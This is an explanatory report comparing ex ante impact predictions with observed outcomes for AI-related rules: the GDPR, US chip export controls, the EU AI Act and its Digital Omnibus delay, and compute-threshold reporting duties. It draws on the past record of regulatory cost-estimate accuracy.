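# Predicted and observed effects of AI regulation

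## What an impact prediction is, and the four measures compared

Before a government regulates artificial intelligence (AI), officials, companies and researchers usually publish estimates of what the rule will cost and what it will change. Some of these rules have now applied for years, so the estimates can be compared with the results. This report does so for four measures: the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs much of the data used to train machine-learning systems; the United States' export controls on advanced chips; the EU's AI Act; and rules that apply to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

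An *ex ante prediction* states, before a rule applies, what the rule will cost or achieve. An *ex post evaluation* measures, after the rule applies, what it did cost or achieve. An *impact assessment* is an official document in which a government, or the European Commission (the EU's executive, which drafts its laws), sets out the expected effects of a proposal. The Commission's *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021) instruct staff to compare the expected situation with the actual one in any evaluation, and generally to evaluate only once they have at least three years of reasonably full data.

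### An invented rule

Suppose a country requires every company that sells software for screening job applications to pay for a yearly bias test. In its impact assessment, the labour ministry predicts that the rule will start next January and apply to 200 companies, and that each test will cost €10,000, for a total of €2 million a year. The ministry expects the companies to correct the faults the tests reveal, and predicts that this will reduce the share of qualified applicants whom the software wrongly rejects from 12% to 8%.

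This forecast rests on a *baseline*, the course of events that the ministry assumes if it makes no rule. Here it assumed that no company would buy a test voluntarily and that wrongful rejections would stay at 12%. If 50 of the 200 companies already pay for tests because their customers insist, the rule adds only €1.5 million. Afterwards, an evaluator isolates the rule's effect by estimating a *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the rule. Many people use the two words interchangeably, but an evaluator estimates the counterfactual from data rather than assuming it in advance.

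The choice of baseline can decide the result. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which checks the impact assessments that departments write, gives several examples in *Counterfactuals* (2020). One assessment put the benefit to business of some aviation rules at £9 billion a year, because it compared them with a world in which every other country adopted the underlying EU regulation and British aircraft stayed on the ground. The department later revised the estimate by comparing the same rules with a world without the EU regulation. For a rule on ships' ballast water, the first estimate of the cost to business was zero, on the reasoning that shipowners would follow the international convention anyway. Against a world without the convention, the same rule cost £7.4 million a year. The RPC also warns that "do nothing" does not mean that things stay as they are, so the baseline for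 a shrinking industry should include the shrinkage. The baseline for a fast-growing industry should likewise include the growth, and in AI a baseline that assumes no change goes out of date quickly.

### The parts of a prediction

The ministry's forecast makes five claims: the rule takes effect on the planned date, it covers 200 companies, each pays €10,000, the companies respond by correcting faults, and wrongful rejections fall by four percentage points. An error in an early claim affects all the later ones. If parliament postpones the rule by two years, testing costs nothing and brings no benefit in those years, however carefully the ministry priced a test. If the legal definition of screening software covers 100 companies instead of 200, the total cost halves and the expected fall in wrongful rejections probably shrinks too. A forecaster who gives each claim an 80% chance of being right,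 provided the earlier ones hold, should give all five together a chance of about 33%.

A prediction's total can be accurate even when its parts are wrong. Suppose a ministry forecasts that a rule will cover 200 companies and that each will spend €10,000 on a test, for a total of €2 million. If the rule turns out to cover 120 companies and a test costs €15,000, the total is €1.8 million, only a tenth below the forecast, because the two errors largely cancel. They may not cancel the next time the ministry uses the same method, so the parts of a prediction are worth scoring separately wherever the record allows.

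### Isolating the effect afterwards

Two years on, wrongful rejections in the invented country have fallen from 12% to 7%. That is lower than the 8% the ministry predicted, but the rule may not have caused the whole fall, because the software may have been improving anyway. *Difference-in-differences* is a common method of allowing for this. The evaluator subtracts the change in a similar group outside the rule from the change in the group under it. Here, the comparison group is a neighbouring country without the rule.

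| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the rule | 12% | 7% | −5 points |
| Neighbour without it | 14% | 11% | −3 points |

The estimated effect is −5 − (−3) = −2 percentage points. The counterfactual is 9%, which is the original 12% minus the neighbour's three-point improvement, and the rule accounts for the remaining drop to 7%. The ministry had predicted an effect of four points, twice the estimate. Its forecast of the final level was close only because it wrongly assumed the level would stay at 12% without the rule, which made the rule look more effective than it was.

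The subtraction works only if the two countries would have followed parallel trends without the rule, and if the rule did not affect the neighbour. The second condition often fails for European rules. CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), a concept paper by the French data-protection authority, notes that most studies of the GDPR's economic effects use difference-in-differences, and that the law's influence outside Europe makes an unaffected control group hard to find. If a vendor sells the same corrected software in both countries, the neighbour also improves because of the rule, and the method understates the effect. CNIL adds that, whatever control group they choose, researchers often cannot separate what a law did from what a large private company did in its name. It gives the example of a study whose results, in its view, really reflected actions by Google Play, the app store.

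### The four measures

**The GDPR** applies to organisations that process the personal data of people in the EU. They need a legal basis for each use of the data, may collect only what a stated purpose requires, and must let people see their data and, in many cases, have it erased. Some must also appoint a data protection officer and assess risky processing in advance. The law covers training datasets that contain identifiable people's names, faces or messages, although it has no chapter on machine learning. The Commission published its proposal and impact assessment in 2012, the EU adopted the law in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. According to CNIL, the 2012 assessment concentrated on the cost of having different rules in different countries and the savings from lighter reporting duties, and also tried to estimate the cost of the data protection officers and risk assessments.

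**The US chip controls** took effect in stages between 7 and 21 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) requires exporters to get a licence to send China certain high-performance chips, computers that contain them, and some of the equipment for making advanced chips. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, reviews most applications for the chips with a presumption of denial. The rule also restricts the help that US persons may give to advanced chip production in China. The government has revised the controls repeatedly since, as Triolo recounts in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*. In October 2023 officials tightened the limits after the chipmaker Nvidia had redesigned its products to fit under them, and in December 2024 they extended the controls on chips and manufacturing equipment. In April 2025 they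 told Nvidia, AMD and Intel that chips the companies had been free to export, including Nvidia's H20, now needed licences. By early 2026 the government was prepared to allow exports of the more powerful H200 under conditions, but as of late February it had approved none.

**The AI Act**, which the Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices and places its main requirements on *high-risk AI systems*, which serve as safety components in regulated products or work in listed fields such as recruitment. Other systems face transparency duties or no duties. A separate chapter covers *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many different tasks, such as OpenAI's GPT models. The Council and the Parliament added that chapter after the Commission had published its impact assessment, so the assessment contains no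 forecast for it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, gives February 2025 as the start date for the bans, August 2025 for the chapter on general-purpose models and August 2026 for most of the rest. It lists the high-risk rules as postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. The law that postponed them, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

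**Compute thresholds** attach duties to a model according to its *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) set the threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Above it, companies had to report to the federal government on their training activities, on who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and how they protected them, and on the results of safety tests. The order also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, a rate that would reach 10^26 in about eleven and a half days. The AI Act's threshold is ten times lower. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that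 a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission must amend the figure when technical progress makes that necessary. Article 55, as quoted in the online compliance guide *GPAI models*, requires providers of such models to test them, including by simulated attack, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and to report serious incidents. The American threshold ended when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump's own order of June 2026 calls for classified benchmarks of cyber capability to decide which models it covers.

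The same five-part chain fits all four, though the contents differ a good deal.

| Measure | Who or what it covers | Main cost | Response to watch for | Intended outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations that process personal data | Staff, procedures, lost uses of data | Collecting less data | Privacy, free flow of data within the EU |
| Chip controls | Exports of listed chips and tools to China | Lost sales | Redesigned chips, Chinese substitutes | Limits on China's military and AI capability |
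| AI Act, high-risk rules | Systems in listed uses and products | Compliance and verification | Changing or withdrawing products | Safety, fundamental rights, trust |
| Compute thresholds | Models above the line | Testing and reporting | Training just below the line | Early warning of dangerous capabilities |

Only the GDPR and the original chip controls are old enough in December 2026 for a proper evaluation under the Commission's three-year rule of thumb. The AI Act's bans have applied for less than two years, and its high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The American reporting duties lasted less than fifteen months.

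### Who makes the predictions

Official assessments are the most complete source, but the bodies that write them have a proposal to defend. A Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the European Commission's assessments, which provides some check on self-interest. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimates that the AI Act would cover 5% to 15% of AI applications, that each member state would need 1 to 25 full-time staff, and that compliance would cost €100 million to €500 million by 2025. The high-risk rules did not apply that year. The summary describes the benefits only as lower risks for citizens and more trust for companies, without giving numbers, so an evaluator can score the predicted costs far more easily than the benefits.

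Agency burden estimates are much narrower. US law requires agencies to estimate how long their forms take to fill in. For the chip controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected 1,700 additional licence applications a year at 29.4 minutes each, or about 833 hours for all exporters combined. This may well be a fair estimate of the paperwork, but it leaves out the sales lost when licences are refused, which are probably most of the cost. Because the rule concerned military and foreign affairs, the bureau did not have to treat it as a "significant regulatory action" or analyse its effects on small firms, and it prepared no such analysis. Agencies also have little reason to report a larger figure than they have to.

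Think tanks and industry groups fill the gap, often with larger estimates and with funders or clients who have a stake in the result. In 2013, the think tank ECIPE made an early estimate of the GDPR's effect on the whole economy, and the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, hosted the study on its website. CNIL calls the study exploratory and says that later data have not confirmed it. But CNIL enforces the GDPR in France and is unlikely to welcome a finding that the law does more harm than good. Triolo, who argues that the chip controls have hurt American toolmakers and sped up the development of Chinese substitutes, is a partner at a consultancy that works on China and technology policy. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but they are a reason to check the method behind a figure before relying on it.

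Forecasting platforms, such as Metaculus, ask participants for the probability of a stated event by a stated date and score the answers. Participants gain by being right, so they have less reason to skew their predictions than a ministry or a lobby does. But the platforms favor certain subjects, because a question needs an answer that everyone will accept on the closing date. "Will the high-risk rules apply by August 2026?" therefore suits a platform much better than "Will the AI Act make people safer?"

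### When a stated aim becomes a prediction

Officials also state aims, and these are the hardest to score. Three weeks before the chip rule, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". A vague aim helps an official persuade allies and deter rivals, but no result could contradict this one. If Chinese companies trail by three months in 2027, a defender can reply that no larger lead was possible. The policy Sullivan was abandoning, of staying "only a couple of generations ahead", was closer to a testable claim because one can count generations of chips.

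Testing the aim requires a quantity and a date. One analyst might predict that at the end of 2027 the best Chinese model will match, on a named benchmark, what the best American model could do at least 18 months earlier. Another might count the advanced chips that Chinese factories produce and reach the opposite verdict from the same events. Whoever picks the measure makes the prediction, and if it fails, that counts more against their version of the aim than against Sullivan's. Even a correct prediction would not show that the controls caused the lead, since an 18-month lead might have existed without them. Triolo asks what the controls have slowed and what the gain has been, but answering him requires a counterfactual that nobody specified in 2022. He also gives no unit for his own claim of collateral damage "many orders of magnitude" in size.

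In its 2025 toolbox for officials, the European Commission recommends using the same indicators before and after a rule applies, and advises that effects that can't be measured afterwards are often not worth predicting. This advice is sound for costs, but applied strictly it would also exclude predictions about much of what AI rules are for, such as protecting fundamental rights. The toolbox does allow officials to look for other indicators that they could measure next time.

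## How accurate impact estimates have been for other regulations

Few AI rules have been in force long enough to evaluate, so the longest record of forecasts and outcomes comes from other regulations, mainly American rules on pollution and workplace safety. Agencies overestimated the total cost of these rules more often than they underestimated it, though economists disagree about whether these errors amount to a bias. Agencies also tended to overestimate what the rules would achieve.

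### Twenty-five rules checked afterwards

For *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, economists at the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, asked more than 50 experts for rules that had both an agency's cost estimate from before the rule applied and a fairly detailed study of the cost afterwards. They found only 25 such rules. Several experts believed there was evidence that the costs of other particular rules had been over- or underestimated, but the economists could not find it. Eighteen of the 25 rules came from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), four from California and three from other countries.

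They called an estimate accurate if the later figure fell within the agency's range, or within 25% of its single best figure. For each rule, they scored the estimates of the reduction in pollution or other harm, the cost per unit of reduction, and the total cost.

| | Too high | About right | Too low | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction achieved | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
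| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The abstract and conclusions of the 1999 paper report six underestimates of total cost, but its results section reports two underestimates of total cost and six of cost per unit. The journal version, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), expanded the sample to 28 rules and found that estimates of total cost were too high for 14 and too low for three.

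EPA and OSHA overestimated unit costs about as often as they underestimated them. Their estimates of total cost were too high mainly because they expected the rules to remove more pollution, or protect more workers, than the rules did. A rule that removes half the expected tonnage at the expected cost per ton has half the expected total cost and half the expected benefit. State and foreign agencies overestimated unit costs in six of seven cases. Agencies also overestimated costs for seven of the eight rules that relied on prices or tradable permits. Such rules are rare, and Harrington and colleagues worried that including so many had made their sample unusually prone to overestimation.

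### Why the estimates were wrong

The usual explanation is innovation. In 1986, analysts forecasting the cost of phasing out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, did not expect HFC-134a to replace the CFC used in refrigeration. Nobody could yet make the compound commercially, but from 1991 most new car air conditioners in the United States contained it. Sometimes the innovation was simple. According to one forecast, a limit on the toxic chemical hexachlorobenzene would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Farmers took precautions once the limit applied, and had to destroy three.

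Innovation also takes time, and Harrington and colleagues point out that an industry's protests can delay a rule. If companies use the delay to find cheaper methods, the original cost forecast looks too high, although it might have been about right for the original date. In some cases the innovation never came. OSHA expected new engineering controls to reduce lead in the air of smelters, but they did not materialise and the industry relied on protective gear for workers.

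Incomplete compliance also lowered costs. Spending on OSHA's standard for coke ovens fell far below the forecast, mainly because of it. *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses* (Harrington and Morgenstern, 2004) gives the failure to implement rules fully as the main reason agencies had overestimated both costs and benefits. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) had earlier considered their sample too small to rank the causes.

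Agencies also used wrong baselines. OSHA overestimated how many workers its cotton dust rule would affect. Forecasts for the 1990 acid-rain programme left out about two million tons of sulphur dioxide reductions that railway deregulation and other outside changes would have caused anyway.

Other errors came from the way agencies prepare estimates. Agencies often soften a rule after proposing it, sometimes only days before publishing the final text, and do not always redo the estimate, though the evidence for this is anecdotal. The EPA division that set limits on industrial wastewater routinely aimed for an upper bound instead of a best guess. An agency that underestimates costs may also find its rule harder to defend in court. Companies complain when an estimate is too low, so agencies tend to correct underestimates but not overestimates.

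### Does frequent overestimation show bias?

Simpson (2011), an economist at the EPA, argued in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* that frequent overestimates do not prove that regulators' estimates are biased. Estimates are biased if their errors do not average out to zero, and Simpson showed that an unbiased forecaster can still overestimate most of the time.

Averaging the ratios of estimated to actual costs can make unbiased estimates look too high. Suppose an agency writes ten rules and knows that nine will cost €80 million each and one will cost €280 million, but not which one. The average is €100 million, so that is an unbiased estimate for each rule. Nine of the ten estimates are too high, but together they add up to €1 billion, the same as the actual costs. Reviewers who average the ratios get 0.9 × 100/80 + 0.1 × 100/280, or about 1.16, and may conclude that the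 agency overestimates costs by 16%. If the agency responded by cutting every estimate to €80 million, nine estimates would be exactly right, but the total would be 20% too low.

The average ratio of estimated to actual cost makes estimates look too high even when actual costs are spread symmetrically around the estimate. In Simpson's example, a rule costs 50 or 150 with equal probability. An estimate of 100 is too high half the time and too low half the time, but the ratios are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33.

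The argument about frequency requires costs to be skewed, with many modest outcomes and a few very large ones. Simpson gives reasons to expect this. Agencies often calculate total cost by multiplying the cost per company by the number of companies, and the product of two uncertain numbers tends to be skewed even if neither number is. For example, if both are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their product averages 0.25 but falls below that average about 60% of the time. Companies may also find cheap ways to comply with most rules but face very high costs under a few.

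But a mild skew doesn't explain the record very well. If 59% of outcomes fell below the estimate, a split of 14 overestimates to three underestimates would be unusual. The 25% test also allows for small errors, so the nine estimates in the €80 million example would count as accurate. For all nine to fail the test, the skew would have to be stronger, for example with nine rules at €70 million and one at €370 million.

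Simpson then tested for bias directly, using the 18 rules for which he could find clear totals from before and after. He fitted a line relating the estimates to the outcomes. Unbiased estimates should give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. He got 0.948 and −0.092, and both differences were within the margin of error. Individual estimates were often far off, ranging from about a fifth of the later figure to 11 times as much, and he suggests the problem may be inaccuracy more than bias. Only one of the 18 rules came from the EPA. Simpson acknowledges in the published version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2014), that failing to find bias in so little data is weak evidence that there is none.

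### What later reviews found

The White House budget office found a much more even split between overestimates and underestimates in *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (OMB, 2005), which examined 47 federal rules, including 15 that Harrington and colleagues had used. Of the 40 rules with usable cost figures, agencies had overestimated costs for 16, underestimated them for 12 and been about right on 12. The extra overestimates all came from efficiency standards for household appliances, whose prices fell more than the Department of Energy had expected.

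The two reviews differ partly because of judgement calls. Harrington and colleagues scored the total cost of the coke oven standard as an overestimate because the industry spent less than OSHA had forecast. OMB scored it as an underestimate because the required controls had proved infeasible, which suggested that full compliance would have cost more than the forecast. The two teams also reached opposite conclusions about OSHA's lead standard and the EPA's ban on dinoseb, a pesticide used on peanuts. In samples this small, a few such disagreements can change the overall result.

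The European studies that Simpson summarises found that costs were overestimated more often than underestimated. MacLeod and colleagues applied the 25% test to eight British rules in 2006 and found the cost estimate too high for five, too low for two and about right for one. In the same year, Oosterhuis and colleagues found that the estimates for four of five EU environmental laws were at least double the actual costs. Dutch forecasts from 1989 were more accurate. Their total for eight rules, slightly over €12 billion, was only 13% above the later figure. Oosterhuis and colleagues attribute this accuracy to the country's relatively good statistics.

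More recent American work has not settled the question. *Retrospective Study of the Costs of EPA Regulations* (EPA, 2014) presented four case studies of the agency's own rules, but a shortage of comprehensive cost data often limited its conclusions. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) reviewed nine new studies with 34 comparisons across 24 rules and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. Several of the studies found that agencies had used outdated information about what companies were already doing, which inflated both estimates.

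Morgenstern's review also includes an underestimate of costs, which supports Simpson's argument. The EPA requires fuel suppliers to blend renewable fuels into petrol and diesel, or to buy credits from others who do. In 2013 and 2014, credit prices implied costs as much as 1,400% above the EPA's estimate, because advanced biofuels developed more slowly than the agency had assumed and it had not allowed for uncertainty in fuel demand and prices. Speculation probably pushed up the peaks, but average prices also implied costs well above the forecast.

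### How often anyone checks the benefits

Agencies overestimate benefits more often than they underestimate them. OMB found 19 overestimates, 18 accurate estimates and two underestimates. Twelve of the accurate estimates were for pesticide bans, which were right by definition because a ban removes all of the pesticide. Excluding those, agencies overestimated the benefits of 19 out of 27 rules. Overestimates were less predominant in the studies that Morgenstern reviewed. The Cato Institute's *Presume Much* counts 10 of 22 benefits as overestimated by at least 25%, six as underestimated and six as roughly right. Cato is a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, but its count is consistent with the slight tendency to overestimate that Morgenstern describes.

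Some rules had no detectable effect. In one of the studies Morgenstern reviewed, Lutter examined a rule that required egg farmers to control a strain of salmonella found almost exclusively in eggs. He compared illnesses from that strain with those from other strains common in poultry, before and after the rule, and could not rule out that the rule had no effect.

Impact estimates are rarely checked against actual results. Between 1981 and 2004, OMB reviewed 190 major rules with expected effects of more than $100 million a year on business or on state and local governments. As far as it knew, nobody had gone back to establish what most of them had cost or achieved, and no general law required agencies to do so. Harrington and Morgenstern write that studies of whether pollution fell after a rule are common, but studies of actual costs are scarce. To estimate a rule's benefits, researchers also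 have to establish how much of the fall in pollution the rule caused and what it was worth.

OSHA's ergonomics rule of 2000 shows how much the baseline can matter. The agency predicted that ten years of compliance would reduce muscle and joint injuries at work from about 647,000 to 517,000. Congress repealed the rule before it took effect, yet injuries had fallen to about 435,000 by 2003. If the rule had survived, an evaluator who only compared injuries before and after would have called it a great success. OSHA's baseline was wrong, but injuries might have fallen further with the rule in place, so the fall doesn't support OMB's conclusion that the rule would probably have been counterproductive.

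### How far this record applies to AI rules

A forecaster could use these rules as a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases whose outcomes serve as a starting point. But almost all the cost comparisons cover only direct spending on compliance. In economic models that Harrington and colleagues cite, the long-run cost of American regulation to society is 30% to 50% higher than that spending. The gap could be much larger for chip export controls, because their main cost is probably lost sales.

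AI also changes faster than coke ovens or peanut farming, and Morgenstern notes that estimating becomes harder when production and control technologies are changing rapidly. The direction of the error is hard to predict. Companies may automate much of the testing and paperwork, which would make cost forecasts look too high, as they did for CFCs. But if a rule depends on something that does not yet exist, such as a reliable test for a dangerous capability, its cost could exceed the forecast, as it did for renewable fuels.

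The number of companies or products an AI rule covers often depends on how officials and courts interpret a definition. Similar uncertainty has caused large errors in estimates for other regulations. The EPA left items such as batteries and fluorescent lamps out of its cost estimates for three hazardous-waste rules, partly because it was unsure whether the rules covered them, and officials later decided that they did. A later exemption for these wastes saved an estimated $200 million in costs that the original estimates had missed, according to a study by Fraas and Lutter cited by Harrington and colleagues. A phrase like "high-risk AI system" is at least as open to interpretation as the definitions in those rules.

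Most of the companies in these samples wanted to comply cheaply, and some did not comply, but few had a reason to defeat the purpose of the rule. The closest case in Morgenstern's review concerns endangered species, where landowners may have rushed to develop their land before officials could designate it as protected habitat. China's government and chip companies have a much stronger motive to defeat export controls, and they can keep looking for new ways around them after each revision. An estimate of what export controls will achieve therefore depends on how they respond, unlike an estimate of what a scrubber or a seat belt will cost.

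## Whether the rules took effect as written and on time

Harrington and colleagues could check a cost estimate only if someone had later studied the rule in operation, so nearly all the rules in their sample had taken effect. Their results therefore can't show how often planned rules take effect late, in a different form or not at all. This has happened to several of the best-known AI rules, and most forecasts did not allow for it. For example, the European Commission's 2021 assessment estimated what compliance with the AI Act would cost by 2025, but the final law set the first high-risk requirements for August 2026, and legislators then postponed them further.

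A law enters into force when it becomes legally valid, but companies usually have to comply only from a later date, and officials may start enforcing it later still. The AI Act's bans, for example, applied from February 2025, but its chapter on penalties applied only from August 2025, so for the first six months authorities had no power under the Act to fine a company for breaking a ban. A forecast of costs or benefits depends mostly on when companies change what they do, which may not be on any of the legal dates.

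### How the high-risk rules slipped

The AI Act of 2024 required high-risk systems in listed fields such as recruitment to comply from 2 August 2026, and those built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices to comply from 2 August 2027. Its broad requirements for these systems cover data governance, documentation, human oversight and robustness, and leave most of the technical detail to *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. Without one, the company has to decide for itself what adequate robustness means and defend its answer to a regulator.

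In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce the standards by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline, they missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management in companies that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026. By then the original start date for the listed uses had passed, and the other standards were still in development.

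The Commission found that national governments were also late in designating the authorities that would supervise the rules and the bodies that would certify some of the systems.

The chapter on general-purpose models applied on schedule in August 2025 without standards, so missing standards did not make a postponement inevitable. The Commission had still not requested any for those models by October 2026. Providers can instead use a code of practice, which offers practical help but no presumption of compliance. A code is probably easier to arrange for the few companies that build such models than for everyone who sells recruitment software or medical devices. For the high-risk rules, the substitutes for standards were late too. The European Union's amending regulation lists delays in "common specifications, and alternative guidance" alongside the delays in standards.

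In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the Act. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) warned that the delays could raise compliance costs significantly, and tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. The rules would apply to the listed uses six months after the Commission confirmed that these were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. For products, they would apply 12 months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028.

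Niestadt (2026) describes the reactions in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, wanted to turn the two outer limits into fixed dates. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA asked for a full year after the standards were in place. Non-governmental organisations and citizens disputed that the timetable needed to change. The Parliament and the Council chose the fixed dates.

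The Parliament approved the law on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports. The Council approved it on 29 June. Both dates come from the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, although the Parliament's timeline gives 29 May as the adoption date. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. It gave providers of systems in the listed fields another 16 months to comply, and providers of systems built into products another 12 months.

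The high-risk rules imposed some costs despite the delay. The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on the delay only on 7 May, less than three months before the original deadline, and a cautious company would have started preparing long before that. Once the rules apply, a company that put at least one unit of a system on the EU market by the cut-off date can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. The later start probably exempts more systems, though software that changes often may not stay exempt for long.

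The new dates could slip, as the August 2026 date did, so it would be a mistake for forecasters to treat December 2027 as certain. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". To give companies the notice that the Commission thought necessary in its original proposal, the standards for the listed uses would have to be ready by 2 June 2027 and those for products by 2 August 2027. The full year that the telecoms associations wanted would have required the standards for the listed uses by 2 December 2026. Because the dates are fixed, the rules will apply whether or not the standards exist, unless legislators postpone them again.

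### The law assessed and the law passed

Apart from the delays, the 2021 assessment did not cover everything in the final AI Act. The Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models, a duty on companies to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough (which the law calls AI literacy), and a duty on some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. These omissions mattered, since relief from the literacy duty made up more than half of the savings that the Commission estimated for the Omnibus in 2025.

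An evaluator who compares the Commission's 2021 forecast with the Act's eventual costs will need to separate any errors in estimating the cost of the proposed duties from the cost of duties that legislators added later. The Commission could hardly have priced the later duties, but their absence from the forecast still matters to a company that used it to plan its budget.

The Commission did no impact assessment for the Omnibus. It said the amendments were "technical in nature" and left no policy options that an assessment could usefully compare. Instead, it published a staff working document with estimated savings based largely on the 2021 assessment. Niestadt notes that the Commission's toolbox requires an assessment when a proposal is expected to have major effects or the Commission has a choice between policy options. The EU institutions have also agreed that initiatives in the Commission's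 work programme, such as the Omnibus, should generally have an assessment.

The Commission's argument is weak on the start date. It could have kept the original dates, set later ones, or waited for the standards with a notice period of six months or a year, and each option would have had different drawbacks for companies and for the people the rules protect. Lack of time is a better defence, because the Commission made its proposal less than nine months before the deadline and a full assessment might have left too little time to pass the law.

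Legislators then changed the Omnibus as well. The Commission had proposed replacing companies' AI literacy duty with a duty on governments and the Commission to promote AI literacy. The final law keeps a duty on companies, but only to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy. The Commission had also proposed that providers no longer register systems that fall within a listed field but that they judge not to be high-risk. The final law keeps the registration but requires less information. Both changes probably make the savings smaller than the Commission estimated, because companies keep duties it had expected to remove.

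The Omnibus also contains rules that nobody had forecast in 2021. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to Agence Europe, the ban on non-consensual images followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. The Omnibus also moves the requirements for machinery out of the AI Act, and the Commission must write equivalent ones under the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

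### Repeals and replacements in the United States

American rules have ended more abruptly. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025, ending the reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 requiring quarterly reports, but had not finalized it when the order was revoked. The July 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal, so from then on the order's survival depended largely on the November election.

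The AI Diffusion Rule is harder to classify. The Biden administration issued it in its last week to require licences for exporting advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models to much of the world. According to a decision by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026), the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. Two days before that, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

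At that point the department had only stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, though many accounts describe it as withdrawn. A year later the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a final rule, apparently meant to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule, to the White House for review in February 2026 and took it back in March. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

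The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking transactions against the unenforced rule because the government has five years to bring a case. A company that followed this advice would have had some compliance costs under a rule that officials had publicly abandoned. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, reports that the bureau formally repealed the rule in November 2026. This fits Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), which describes a rule that restored earlier licence requirements for some groups of countries and added new ones for five others. The bureau filed that rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

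California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols and to be able to shut the models down. Opponents predicted that it would drive developers out of the state, and supporters predicted that it would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Neither prediction can be tested because the bill never became law. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so the forecasts about SB 1047 mostly don't apply to it.

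Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI systems in May 2024, to apply from February 2026. Legislators first delayed it to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, so the original never took effect. Morrison Foerster (2026) calls the new law a "lighter-touch regulatory regime" that drops some of the duties on developers and on the companies that use their systems. It focuses on transparency, documentation and consumers' rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them.

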